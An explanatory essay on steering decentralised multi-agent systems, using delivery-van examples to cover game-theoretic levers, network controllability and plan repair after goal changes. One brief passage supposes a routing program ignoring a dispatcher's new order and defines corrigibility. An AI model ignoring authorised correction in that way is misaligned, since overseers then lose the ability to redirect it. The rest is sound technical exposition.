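# Steering decentralised multi-agent systems by changing their goals or constraints from outside

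## What does it mean to control agents that make their own plans?

A decentralised multi-agent system is a group of people, programs or machines that each choose their own actions. Drivers in a city and traders in a market are examples. Someone outside the group can often change what its members want or what they are allowed to do, without choosing their actions for them.

Suppose a delivery firm's vans plan their own routes, and partway through the morning the dispatcher tells them all that medicine now goes before parcels. The dispatcher doesn't specify routes, so the vans carrying medicine each work out a new one. Several take the same road to the same hospital and cause a jam. Across town, a van carrying only parcels waits for a handover, but its partner has left for the hospital. Every van followed the order, and the jam and the missed handover came from how their separate choices combined.

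The dispatcher can use ideas from control theory (the mathematics of influencing systems that change over time), game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices), economics and computer science. Some words have different meanings in different fields, so the terms need defining first.

### Agents, plans and a controller

An agent is a person, program or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective. The objective is what the agent tries to achieve, written as an instruction, a reward or a payoff (a number attached to each outcome). A constraint is a limit on the actions it may take. A plan is the series of actions an agent intends to take, and it usually depends on a guess about what the others will do. A commitment is another agent's promise that the plan depends on, such as a promise to turn up for a handover.

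These definitions are not fully settled. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* says that what counts as a single agent "has resisted a definitive answer", and loosely describes a multi-agent system as several autonomous entities with diverging information, diverging interests, or both. The vans fit this description on diverging information alone, since each knows its own load and the street in front of it.

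The controller is whoever can change the agents' objectives, constraints or signals from outside but does not choose their actions. Chen and Yu (2023) point out in *Exact Controllability for Mean-Field Type Linear Game-Based Control Systems* that traditional control theory assumes the things being controlled have no intelligence or aims of their own. In the systems they study, by contrast, a regulator announces its move, the agents respond by playing a game among themselves, and the regulator has to work with the outcome. Similarly, the traffic that follows the dispatcher's message depends on how the agents adjust to one another, which the dispatcher does not direct.

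King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on rules for multi-agent systems, contrasts programming agents directly with governing them from above by rules, rewards and penalties. Often only governing is possible, because the agents are human or because other people wrote their software and may replace it at any time.

Planning everything centrally also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. *Flexible Centralization in Multi-agent Learning & Control*, an Interconnects newsletter essay about groups of drones, describes two pure designs. Under decentralised control, each drone acts only on what it picks up from its neighbours. Under centralised control, one computer plans for all the drones, which requires a link to each of them and an amount of computation that grows at least with the square of their number. In an intermediate design, a central planner steers the agents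 in a general direction and they decide the rest, much as a hive directs its bees towards pollen but leaves them to make their own decisions in the field. Any decentralised system with a controller falls somewhere between the two pure designs.

### Best responses and equilibrium

How agents respond to a change in their goals or constraints depends on what they expect from each other, as a very small game can show. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses a game with two self-driving vehicles and two roads. Here the vehicles are vans, and the roads are a motorway and a coast road. A van gets a payoff of 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the coast road. If both vans pick the same road, they get in each other's way, which lowers each van's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. In the table, van 1's payoff comes first in each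 cell.

| | Van 2 takes the motorway | Van 2 takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| **Van 1 takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Van 1 takes the coast road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If van 2 takes the motorway, van 1 gets 3 on the motorway and 2 on the coast road. If van 2 takes the coast road, van 1 gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the coast road. Either way, the motorway is van 1's best response, meaning the action that gives it the highest payoff given what the other agent does. The game is symmetrical, so the same holds for van 2, and both vans end up on the motorway with 3 each.

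Neither of them can now do better by switching alone. A combination of choices with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) described it as a set of strategies that counters itself, meaning that each player's strategy does as well as any could against the others' strategies. Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities.

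An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Together the vans collect 6 points on the motorway, and they would collect 8 if one of them took the coast, yet no van has made a mistake or disobeyed. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control problems, in which an agent fails to act on the objective of the person it works for, from cooperation problems, in which agents may serve their own people faithfully and still do badly as a group. They prove that the loss from bad cooperation can be arbitrarily large even when every agent is under perfect control and the game has only one equilibrium.

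### Five things a controller can change

A controller who wants one van on each road can try several methods, which act on different parts of the game.

An outside controller can change the agents' objectives. If each van tries to maximise the combined payoff instead of its own, crowding the motorway scores 6 and splitting up scores 8, so one of them has reason to leave the motorway. The order to put medicine first was a change of this sort.

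It can change constraints, for example by barring van 2 from the motorway. Van 1 then gets 6 by driving there alone, and van 2 gets 2 on the coast. This works only if van 2 stays off the motorway. King distinguishes hard constraints (such as a locked gate), which an agent cannot break, from soft ones (such as a no-entry sign), which it can break, perhaps for a penalty. A soft constraint backed by a fine acts as a price. If van 2 is fined half a point for using the motorway, it still gets 2.5 there after the fine, against 2 on the coast, so it keeps using the motorway.

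Prices and rewards change what it costs agents to get what they want, without changing what they want. Their effects can be abrupt. If both vans face the same motorway toll, a toll below 1 point changes nothing, because the crowded motorway is still better than the coast road. Between 1 and 6 points, having both vans on the motorway is no longer an equilibrium, but having one on each road is. Above 6, both vans take the coast road and get 0 each, which is worse than having no toll. A controller who has noticed only that tolls reduce congestion on the motorway could easily set the toll too high.

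Giving agents information is a subtler way to steer them, since it changes neither the payoffs nor the permitted actions. Without a toll, telling a van where the other one is going makes no difference, because the motorway is the best response to both roads. With a toll of 2, the information determines which road the van should choose, because a van that learns the other has already taken the motorway does better on the coast.

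Finally, the controller can change which agents take part. If it withdraws van 2, van 1 has the motorway to itself. It can also add agents, including its own. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) distinguishes steering by payments, which requires the authority to alter other agents' payoffs, from steering through one's own play, where a participant influences the others only through its own actions. For example, a firm that runs a slow lorry up and down the motorway may shift the traffic without needing permission to change anyone's objective.

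These levers overlap, because each agent is part of every other agent's surroundings. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this overlap by intervening on one chosen agent so that its new behaviour changes the conditions the others face. The overlap also makes it hard to learn why an intervention worked. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) gives the case of a designer who adds a communication channel and sees coordination improve. The gain might come from better information, an implicit commitment between the agents, or a shift in which of them effectively decides. A designer who measures only the outcome cannot tell these explanations apart, and so has little basis for working out why the same fix fails elsewhere.

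### Four questions inside one word

*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) gives the exact definition used in control theory: a system is controllable if, for any two states, some input can move it from the first to the second in finite time. For linear systems, a matrix calculation can determine whether this holds. Outside control theory, people use "controllable" much more loosely and tend to mix up four different questions.

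One question is whether the controller can reach the target. That depends on what the controller can change as much as on the agents. No toll that falls equally on both vans can guarantee that van 1, and not van 2, leaves the motorway. A toll of 2 points that only van 1 pays does guarantee it in equilibrium, because van 2 prefers the motorway whatever van 1 does, and van 1 then prefers the coast. *An Optimization and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative Game Design* (2010) treats prices as the input to a game and analyses which states they can bring about. Reaching a particular target is a narrower demand than full controllability, which covers every starting point and every destination. Most controllers have only one or two destinations in mind.

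Another is whether the controller can predict the response before acting. Under the equal toll of 2, a van now gets 1 on a crowded motorway, 4 on an empty one, and the same as before on the coast road. There are three equilibria. In two of them the vans take different roads, and the only difference is which van takes the motorway. In the third, each van picks the motorway at random four times out of five, so they meet there on nearly two days in three. The vans may also not settle into any of these. If both react at the same moment to where the other was yesterday, they leave the crowded motorway together, find the coast road crowded, and go back together the next day. The table is the same in all of these cases. Which one occurs depends on how the vans revise their choices, which the table doesn't show.

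A controller who can't predict how agents will respond may still be able to steer them by making a change, watching the result, and correcting. Engineers call this feedback, because the gap between the actual result and the desired one determines the next input. Liu and Barabási illustrate it with the governor on a steam engine, a pair of weighted balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up. This opens a valve that lets steam escape, which slows the engine down. The governor works without a forecast of the engine's load. Similarly, a dispatcher who knew none of the payoffs could raise the toll by half a point each week and stop once one van had moved, which would happen somewhere just above 1. For this to work, the dispatcher must see where the vans go, and the vans must react one at a time and settle down before the next change. The harm from a wrong step also matters, since a week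 at half a point too much would be trivial on a toll road but a comparable error could be serious in a hospital.

Changing a goal or constraint from outside works only if the change reaches the agents and they accept it. A driver can switch off the phone. A routing program scored on parcels might ignore the message about medicine, or might be unable to receive a new order until it finishes the old one. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets an authorised human correct, redirect or stop it.

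A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, vans that obey every message immediately can be corrected, but their behaviour is still unpredictable if nobody can foresee the traffic jams on their routes.

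## When can an outside signal move every agent where the controller wants?

Control theorists can work out exactly which states a controller can reach if every agent follows a fixed rule and the controller knows that rule. Much of this work uses the leader-follower model, in which the controller sets the state of one agent, the leader, and the other agents, the followers, react to it as they would to any other neighbour. Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues (2012), in *Interacting with networks*, imagine someone dragging a few key robots around so that the rest of the swarm follows. They wanted one operator to pilot several drones, at a time when a single drone needed several operators.

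### Three vans in a line

Imagine three vans on a motorway, where each van is in radio contact only with the vans next to it in the line. The controller drives the leader at any speed u. Each follower adjusts its own speed towards the average speed of its neighbours. If xᵢ is the speed of follower i, its rule is

dxᵢ/dt = the sum, over its neighbours j, of (xⱼ − xᵢ).

Suppose the leader is in the middle. Each follower then has only the leader as a neighbour, so both obey the same equation:

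dx₁/dt = u − x₁
dx₂/dt = u − x₂

Subtracting one equation from the other removes u, so the gap between the followers' speeds shrinks at the same rate whatever the leader does. With time in minutes, a gap of 20 km/h falls to about 7 km/h after one minute and 1 km/h after three. The controller can speed both followers up or slow them both down, but it can't widen the gap between their speeds.

Now suppose the leader is at one end. The first follower hears the leader and the second follower, and the second follower hears only the first:

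dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ + u
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The leader's speed changes reach the second follower later than the first. If the leader speeds up and then brakes hard, the first follower slows down while the second is still going fast. By timing the leader's speed changes correctly, the controller can bring the two followers to any pair of speeds.

### Kalman's rank test

For larger groups, guessing at clever manoeuvres is hopeless, but a calculation settles the matter. Write the followers' equations together as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where the matrix A describes how the followers affect one another and B describes how the signal affects them. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, give the standard test, due to the engineer Rudolf Kalman. With n followers, the system is controllable if and only if the matrix

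[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n. The rank is the number of independent directions among the matrix's columns. B is the direction in which the signal pushes the followers immediately. AB is the direction in which that push spreads as the followers react to it, A²B is the direction in which it spreads as they react to those reactions, and so on. If these directions cover all n dimensions, the controller can combine them to reach any state.

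With the leader in the middle, A = [[−1, 0], [0, −1]] (each inner bracket is a row) and B = [1, 1]. Then AB = [−1, −1], which is a multiple of B, so the rank is 1. With the leader at one end, A = [[−2, 1], [1, −1]] and B = [1, 0]. Then AB = [−2, 1], which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2 and every state is reachable.

Reaching a state is easier than staying there. The second follower's speed is steady only when it matches the first follower's, so any difference the leader creates between their speeds soon disappears. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues note in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (2012) that a controller who wants to hold several quantities at chosen values needs at least as many independent signals as quantities. This is a serious limit on what controllability guarantees, because a dispatcher usually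 wants vans to stay where they are sent.

### Why symmetry gets in the way

Tanner introduced controllability to the study of multi-agent formations in 2004, according to *Interconnection Topologies for Multi-Agent Coordination under Leader-Follower Framework* (Ji, Wang and Wang, 2008). He found that one leader can't control the followers if every agent is linked to every other. Rahmani and colleagues gave a more general reason in 2009. If two followers could swap places without changing the network around the leader, the leader can't steer them independently, as with the two vans on either side of the leader.

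Egerstedt and colleagues describe a way to find such obstructions without calculating a rank. They sort the agents into as few cells as possible, with the leader in a cell by itself, so that all members of a cell have the same number of links to every other cell. One leader can control the whole network only if the network is connected and every follower is alone in its cell. Followers that share a cell converge to the same value whatever the leader does. In one of their examples, six followers fall into cells of one, three and two, so the leader can control at most three independent quantities instead of six. It may still be able to steer the average of each cell, and those averages behave like a smaller network.

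Adding links can therefore weaken control. When every agent is linked to every other, all the followers share one cell and the leader controls only their average. A dispatcher who puts all the vans on one radio channel to improve coordination might lose the ability to direct them separately.

A leader can also fail to control a network that has no symmetry. An earlier draft by Egerstedt and colleagues describes networks in which several chains of followers hang from one leader. If the length of every chain is one more than a multiple of three, the leader can't control the network, even when the chains differ in length and no follower could swap with another. The smallest such case is a line of six vans with the leader second from one end, which leaves one follower on one side and four on the other. Call the lone follower's speed y and the others' speeds x₁ to x₄, counting away from the leader.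 The quantity y − x₁ − x₂ + x₄ then shrinks towards zero at a fixed rate, whatever the leader does.

A network's eigenvectors are patterns of difference between agents that fade without changing shape. One signal can control the whole group if and only if it disturbs every pattern and no two independent patterns fade at the same rate. Control fails in the line of six because the lone follower has a pattern that fades at the same rate as one in the chain of four. *Differential Flatness of Nonlinear Consensus Networks* (2026) extends this condition to agents with nonlinear rules, where it is necessary for flatness, a property that lets a controller calculate the whole input from the planned path of a single output.

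Sending the signal to more agents doesn't always help either. *Graph Controllability Classes for the Laplacian Leader-Follower Dynamics*, by Aguilar and Gharesifard, examines a network of six agents with no symmetry. In its version of the model, the signal is an extra push on agents that go on averaging. Pushing any one agent gives control over all six. But of the 62 ways to give the same push to some but not all of the agents, 14 fail to give full control. In one of the worst failures, pushing two agents together gives the controller only two independent directions out of six, though pushing either one alone would give all six. The paper also constructs larger asymmetric networks in which every choice of recipients fails.

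### Unequal links and driver nodes

So far every follower has given every neighbour equal weight. Zamani and Lin, in *Structural Controllability of Multi-agent Systems* (2009), let the designer choose the weights. Suppose that, in the example of three vans with the leader in the middle, the second follower reacts to the leader twice as fast as the first. Then B = [1, 2] and AB = [−1, −4], so the matrix [B, AB] has rank 2 and the leader can move the two followers to different positions. Zamani and Lin prove that, with one leader, some choice of weights makes the system controllable if and only if the network is connected. They also give weights that restore control over six agents that are all connected to one another.

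A network is structurally controllable if some choice of weights makes it controllable. Almost every other choice then works too, and control fails only when the weights happen to satisfy an exact mathematical relation. Such relations are quite likely in engineered systems, though, because a firm that installs the same software in every van gives all the vans the same weights.

Recent work looks for guarantees that hold despite these coincidences. *On the Strong Structural Controllability of Matrix-Weighted Networks* (2026) examines when leaders keep control under every permitted choice of weights, in networks where each agent has several state variables, such as speed and heading. It uses cells like those of Egerstedt and colleagues to put an upper limit on what the leaders can control. *On Leader Selection for Strong Structural Controllability in Matrix-Weighted Networks* (2026) proves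 that full control requires choosing leaders that break up every symmetrical cell. It also identifies a second obstacle, in which one of the state variables is cut off from the leaders even though the agents are linked.

Liu and colleagues used structural controllability to estimate how many separate signals a real network needs. They counted the nodes that must receive these signals, called driver nodes, by finding the largest set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that no link in this set points to needs its own signal. On a one-way path of four nodes, the set includes all three links, so only the first node needs a signal. If one central node points to three others, the set can include only one link, so the controller has to drive the centre and two of the outer nodes.

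| Network | Nodes | Share that are driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Votes among Wikipedia users | 7,115 | 66.6% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of a nematode worm | 297 | 16.5% |
| Trust among Slashdot users | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

These results surprised Liu and colleagues, who had expected gene networks to be easy to control and social networks to be hard. The driver nodes also tended not to be hubs, the nodes with the most links. A hub passes the same influence to many nodes, so driving it doesn't give separate control over each of them. When Liu and colleagues rewired each network at random without changing how many incoming and outgoing links each node had, the number of driver nodes hardly changed.

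Liu and colleagues also found that dense networks need fewer driver nodes, but in the averaging model a fully connected group is the hardest for one leader to control. The difference comes mostly from the weights, which Liu and colleagues assume are unrelated to one another, whereas the averaging model makes them all equal.

### What the counts leave out

Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics of the driver-node counts but object to the model's assumption that a node receiving no influence keeps its state for ever unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Most real nodes don't behave like that. Proteins break down, and a neuron's activity returns to its baseline. Mathematically, this fading is a link from a node to itself. If every node has such a link, every node has a chosen link pointing at it, so a single signal is enough for any network, provided that it enters at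 nodes from which it can spread to all the rest. Adding these self-links reduces the number of separate signals the yeast network needs from roughly 4,300 to one.

Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one signal could control a cell "neither reasonable nor practical", and take it as evidence that structural controllability is the wrong thing to measure. This seems right, at least for deciding how many agents a controller must reach, because the count depends so heavily on an unrecorded detail.

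The results also change when agents follow other rules of behaviour. In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2016) used models of fruit-fly segmentation, the yeast cell cycle and flower development to test methods that consider only a network's wiring. The methods sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how many variables a controller needs, and also picked the wrong ones. In *On Controlled Sinusoidal Phase Coupling* (2009), Klein, Lalish and Morgansen studied followers that adjust their heading by the sine of its difference from each neighbour's heading. A leader in the middle of three such agents can steer both followers separately unless they start out aligned, because the same signal turns them by different amounts when their headings differ. But one leader can never control a chain of four or more. With averaging followers,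 a leader in the middle of three agents cannot steer the other two separately, but a leader at the end of a chain can control a chain of any length.

### How strong the signal must be

Kalman's test places no limit on the size of the signal. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, measure control effort by the signal's energy, the sum of its squares over time. They give the example of a line of n agents in which each agent passes half of its state to the next at every step, and the controller drives only the first. The line passes Kalman's test at any length, but to move the last agent by 1 unit, the controller must send a signal of 2ⁿ⁻¹, because the signal halves at every link. With 11 agents, the signal is 1,024 and its energy is about a million, and with 21 agents the energy is about a trillion.

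This isn't limited to lines. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in stable networks where influence between any two agents is equal in both directions, the energy needed for the hardest targets grows at least exponentially with the number of agents if the number of driven agents stays fixed. To keep the energy below a fixed limit as the network grows, the controller must drive a constant fraction of the agents. For a large group, then, one leader often suffices in theory but not in practice. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* that the energy is feasible when every agent is driven, but a controller who can do that has little need of a leader.

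A controller who needs to steer only some of the agents can drive fewer nodes. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) prove in *Target control of complex networks* that one driven node in a one-way branching network can control any set of targets that all lie at different distances from it. The signal reaches each target at a different time, so the controller can schedule a separate value for each.

### One signal for everyone

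The dispatcher usually sends one message to all the vans at once. In the averaging model, such a broadcast can control the vans' average speed but not their speeds relative to one another. Suppose the vans keep averaging their speeds with their neighbours' while the dispatcher gives them all the same extra acceleration. The broadcast adds the same amount to every van's speed, so the gaps between their speeds close exactly as they would have without it. Aguilar and Gharesifard note that this holds for any network of two or more agents, and the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the same result. A broadcast is enough if only the average matters.

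Broadcasts work much better when agents add up their neighbours' states instead of averaging them. After a common push, an agent with many neighbours receives more in the next round than an agent with few, so their states begin to differ. The mathematician Chris Godsil conjectured that a single broadcast can control almost all networks of this kind, meaning that if one picks a network at random from all those with n nodes, the probability that it is controllable approaches 1 as n grows. O'Rourke and Touri proved this in *On a conjecture of Godsil concerning controllable random graphs* (2015). *Eigenvectors and controllability of non-Hermitian random matrices and directed graphs* (2020) extends the result to random networks with one-way links. A single broadcast still fails when every agent has the same number of neighbours, as in a ring, because the push continues to affect them all equally.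 The adding rule is also a rather artificial model of vans or robots, since states that are repeatedly summed tend to grow without limit.

A controller who relies on any of these results must also know the network. *Controllability of multi-agent dynamical systems with a broadcasting control signal* (Yoon, Rowlinson and colleagues, 2014) studies identical agents that receive a common signal as well as messages from one another, and examines how fragile control is when some connections are hidden or broken. In the example of three vans with a leader at one end, a single hidden or broken link can reduce the rank from 2 to 1. If the leader and the far follower have a radio link that the controller doesn't know about, the two followers become interchangeable and the controller can no longer separate them. If instead the link between the followers breaks, the far follower receives nothing.

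Liu and colleagues found that in most of the real networks they studied, few or no links would raise the number of driver nodes if lost. But losing a link can still change which nodes the controller has to drive, and a controller who hasn't noticed the break will go on driving the old ones.

### When the rule itself changes

A controller who can design the agents' behaviour as well as the signal has more freedom. In *Broadcast Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, Azuma, Yoshimura and Sugie give every agent the same signal and allow no communication between agents. They design both the signal and each agent's response to it so that the group reaches its goal over time with probability 1, and they demonstrate the method in a simulation and an experiment.

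A controller who changes the agents' objectives is usually in a weaker position, because the change alters how they behave without letting the controller choose the new behaviour. Everything above depends on A and B staying fixed while the controller varies u. An order to put medicine before parcels changes A and B, since a van with new priorities reacts differently to the vans around it. Agents may then keep revising their decision rules as they see what the others do, and if their objectives are private, the controller may have to rely on feedback instead of a calculated signal.

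Even a small, one-off change to the rule can make a calculated signal miss its target. In the line of eleven agents, a signal of 1,024 moves the last agent by 1 unit when each agent passes on half of its state. If a new objective leads each agent to pass on 60 per cent instead, the line still passes Kalman's test, but the same signal moves the last agent by about 6 units.

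## What happens to plans under way when a goal or constraint changes?

The followers in the last section only reacted to their neighbours from moment to moment, so a new rule left no work unfinished. Agents that plan ahead are harder to redirect because, by the time a controller changes their objectives, they have unfinished work that other agents' plans rely on.

### A change on day 5

Suppose the delivery firm hires five contractors to turn an empty warehouse into a parcel depot. Each contractor plans their own days around the dates the others have promised.

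| Contractor | Front half | Back half | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Day 1 | Day 2 | Nobody |
| Shelf fitter | Days 3–5 | Days 6–8 | Designer |
| Robot programmer | Days 3–6 | Days 7–10 | Designer |
| Electrician | Days 9–10 | Days 11–12 | Shelf fitter |
| Tester | Days 13–14 | Days 13–14 | Electrician and programmer |

The fitter and the electrician share one hired lift, so only one of them can work at a time. The fitter has promised to finish and hand over the lift by the end of day 8. The electrician and the programmer have each promised the tester that they will finish by the end of day 12, which gives the programmer two days to spare. The electrician is working at a bakery on days 6 to 8, and the bakery has told a decorator to come on day 9. The depot should open on day 15.

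At the end of day 5, the firm announces that the back half must be a cold store for medicine. Each job in the cold store will take as long as the job it replaces. The drawing of the back half is now useless, and the fitter and the programmer have no reason to carry out the next part of their plans. The designer needs day 6 to draw the cold store, so the fitter can't start on its shelves until day 7 and can't hand over the lift on day 8. The electrician's work has hardly changed, but the plan to start it on day 9 depended on the fitter's promise, and the tester's plan depended on the electrician's. The lift is idle on day 6, so anyone who could use it has a reason to claim it.

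The contractors could keep every promise they had made by finishing the parcel depot before starting on the cold store. But the new drawing would have to wait until day 15, while the fitter took down the parcel shelves at the back. The new shelves would take until day 18, the wiring until day 20 and the testing until day 22, so the medicine depot would open eight days late. The firm would also have paid for 12 days of work that it then scrapped: one of drawing, three of shelving, four of programming, two of wiring and two of testing.

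Under plan repair, they keep the old plan and alter only what the change affects. The designer redraws the back half on day 6, the fitter works on days 7 to 9, the electrician on days 10 to 13 and the tester on days 14 and 15. The programmer loses nothing because the front half takes until the end of day 6. The depot opens a day late and only the old drawing is scrapped, but the fitter and the electrician each break a promise.

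If they replan from scratch and aim only for the earliest opening, they use the idle lift. The electrician wires the front half on days 6 and 7, the fitter works on days 8 to 10, and the electrician comes back for days 11 and 12. The depot opens on time, but the fitter and the electrician's job at the bakery both finish two days later than promised, and the bakery has to put off the decorator. Replanning from scratch keeps no record of such promises. A planner who knew about the bakery could have borrowed the electrician for day 6 alone and still opened the depot on time.

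| Response | Days of work scrapped | Promises broken | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish first | 12 | 0 | 8 days |
| Repair the plan | 1 | 2 | 1 day |
| Replan from scratch | 1 | 3 | None |

The best choice depends on how much harm a late opening would do compared with a broken promise. The firm can't easily judge this, because it knows the opening date but has no view of the bakery.

### When to drop a promise, and whom to tell

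Counting broken promises doesn't measure how much warning people get. If the fitter calls the electrician on day 5, the electrician can arrange to start a day later. If the fitter says nothing, the electrician turns up on day 9, finds the lift in use and loses a day's work.

Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, argues that all coordination between agents can be reduced to commitments and the rules for reconsidering them, which he calls conventions. A convention specifies when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it should do then.

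Jennings builds on a model of individual commitment that Cohen and Levesque published in 1990. In that model, an agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and will keep wanting to until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone. A change of objective from outside usually removes the reason. For example, the fitter could still put up parcel shelves at the back of the warehouse, but no longer has a reason to.

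Jennings objects that this model builds the rule for giving up into the definition of commitment, so it can't describe an agent that sticks to a goal whatever happens. Treating the rule as a separate convention lets a designer change when agents give up without redefining commitment. The convention can also specify whom to tell. In one of Jennings's sample conventions, an agent that drops a commitment must inform every agent whose goal cannot succeed without it, so the fitter would have to call the electrician. If the communication channels aren't overloaded, the agent also informs those that would merely have benefited.

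Teams need a stronger rule. In Cohen and Levesque's later work on joint goals, a team member who privately discovers that the goal is finished or pointless must still make sure that all the others know. A member may therefore have stopped pursuing the goal before the others find out, but they can assume that this member is trying to tell them. Jennings requires at least a version of this rule for any joint commitment. Under Jennings's own convention for teams, members whose plan fails keep the objective while they look for another plan that they can carry out together, then for one with a different team. They abandon the objective only if they find neither.

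An agent can also renegotiate a promise before breaking it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe software assistants that helped to run a research group's meetings for more than six months. When a user might be late, the assistant could tell the other assistants that the meeting would start later. This inconvenienced everyone, but often less than waiting for someone who didn't come. The assistants compared the disruption from each option several steps ahead, because one long postponement can be less disruptive than several short ones.

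### How often should an agent reconsider?

An agent that never reconsiders its plan may spend days on a goal that nobody wants any more, while one that reconsiders constantly gets little done. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared policies for when to reconsider in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which targets appear and vanish while the agent travels towards them. Bold agents carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity, and normal agents were in between. According to Jennings, the bold agents did best and the cautious ones worst at every rate of change tested, but a more sophisticated rule for when to reconsider became much more valuable when the world changed quickly and unpredictably.

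A simple calculation shows why the rate of change matters. Suppose a job takes ten days and is worth something only when complete, and the controller has a fixed chance each day of withdrawing the goal. A bold agent never checks, so every attempt takes ten days. A cautious agent adds a quarter of a day to each day's work to check whether the goal still stands, and stops if it doesn't. The same share of attempts succeeds under either policy, so the better policy is the one that takes less time per attempt on average.

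If the chance of withdrawal is 1 per cent a day, the cautious agent spends about 12 days per attempt and the bold agent does better. At 10 per cent a day, the cautious agent does better, because it abandons so many pointless jobs early that it averages about 8 days. The two policies perform equally well at about 5 per cent. The time spent checking matters just as much, since the cautious agent would never do worse than the bold one if checking took no time.

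This suggests that a controller could help with little effort by reliably announcing every change to the agents concerned. They could then carry out their plans without reconsidering them until an announcement arrives. A difficulty remains because many of the changes that upset an agent's plan come from other agents, as the electrician's did.

### Is it easier to repair a plan or start again?

Repairing a plan is not always less work than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, compared the two in the worst case and found no provable efficiency gain from reusing an old plan. The old plan may be a poor starting point, and finding that out takes time.

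Nebel and Koehler also showed that "conservative" repair, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, can be strictly harder than planning afresh. A planner starting afresh can stop at the first plan that works, but one looking for the most conservative repair must also check that no other working plan keeps more of the old one. For a plan with 20 steps, there are more than a million possible combinations of steps to keep.

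These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary ones can be different. In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues built a repair program that produced new plans faster than replanning did, and these plans were closer to the old ones. This is compatible with the theory, because a practical program can keep whatever parts of the old plan are convenient without proving that it has kept as many as possible. Fox and colleagues called closeness to the old plan "stability", a term they took from control theory by analogy, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025).

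One of their arguments for stability was that other agents can more easily predict and work with an agent whose plans change little. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, point out that nobody had tested this argument on a group of agents, and doubt that counting changed steps is the right measure. In one example, a driver must deliver a package in five steps, all of which involve a truck that has become unavailable. Replacing the truck changes all five steps. Replacing both the truck and the driver also changes five, so the two new plans count as equally close to the old one, though the second takes away a driver whom someone else may have been counting on. Babli and colleagues therefore wrote a repair program that tries to keep using the same resources, or at least the same type.

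The test used pairs of simulated agents with separate goals and some shared equipment. The first agent published where it would leave the equipment, and the second planned around that. Then a problem forced the first agent to change its plan. The table gives the number of trials, out of 20 for each task, in which this change made the second agent's plan fail. The figure in brackets is the average time the second agent lost, in the simulation's units.

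| First agent's method | Deliveries | Mars rovers | Robots behind locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 17 (416) | 12 (14) | 13 (333) |
| Repair that changes few steps | 16 (746) | 12 (16) | 13 (333) |
| Repair that keeps the same resources | 7 (95) | 12 (2) | 0 (0) |

Changing few steps hardly protected the second agent. In the delivery task, the second agent lost more time than under replanning, though part of that loss came from its own repairs, since both agents used the same method. Keeping the same resources protected the second agent much better but left the first agent worse off. In the delivery task, the first agent's plan became 134 units longer on average, compared with 35 under replanning.

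The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other settings, because Babli and colleagues designed the tasks so that the agents would get in each other's way and used a different planning program for each method. The result still makes sense, because the second agent is affected by whether the van is where its plan requires, not by how many steps the first agent changes. In the depot example, the repaired plan did not disrupt the bakery because it left the electrician there until day 8.

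### Nervous schedules and frozen periods

Messages between agents about changes can also cause problems. Jennings describes a system whose agents shared their plans and kept revising them. Reporting every small revision could have set off a chain reaction through the whole system, so the agents reported only significant ones.

Manufacturers call a similar problem nervousness. Their planning software works backwards from a schedule of finished products to orders for parts, and a small change in the schedule can cause a large change in the orders. Suppose a workshop has 10 bicycles in stock. Customers want 6 this week, 5 in each of the next four weeks and 40 in week 6. To avoid setting up the assembly line too often, the workshop builds a batch only when stock would otherwise run out, and each batch covers that week and the next three. The software therefore schedules 16 bicycles for week 2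 and 40 for week 6.

Now suppose one customer cancels a bicycle this week. The stock then lasts until the end of week 2, so the next batch moves to week 3. The four weeks of demand it covers now include week 6, so it grows to 55 bicycles. The workshop had ordered 16 frames and now needs 39 more within a fortnight. If its supplier takes four weeks to deliver, the workshop will run short of frames because of one cancelled bicycle.

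The usual remedy is a frozen period, a stretch of the near future in which the schedule doesn't change. With the first four weeks frozen, the workshop would build its 16 bicycles as planned and keep the cancelled one in stock. But it would also respond more slowly to changes that do matter. If a customer urgently needs 20 bicycles next week, the workshop can supply them only from stock, so a workshop with a long frozen period must hold more stock or disappoint more customers.

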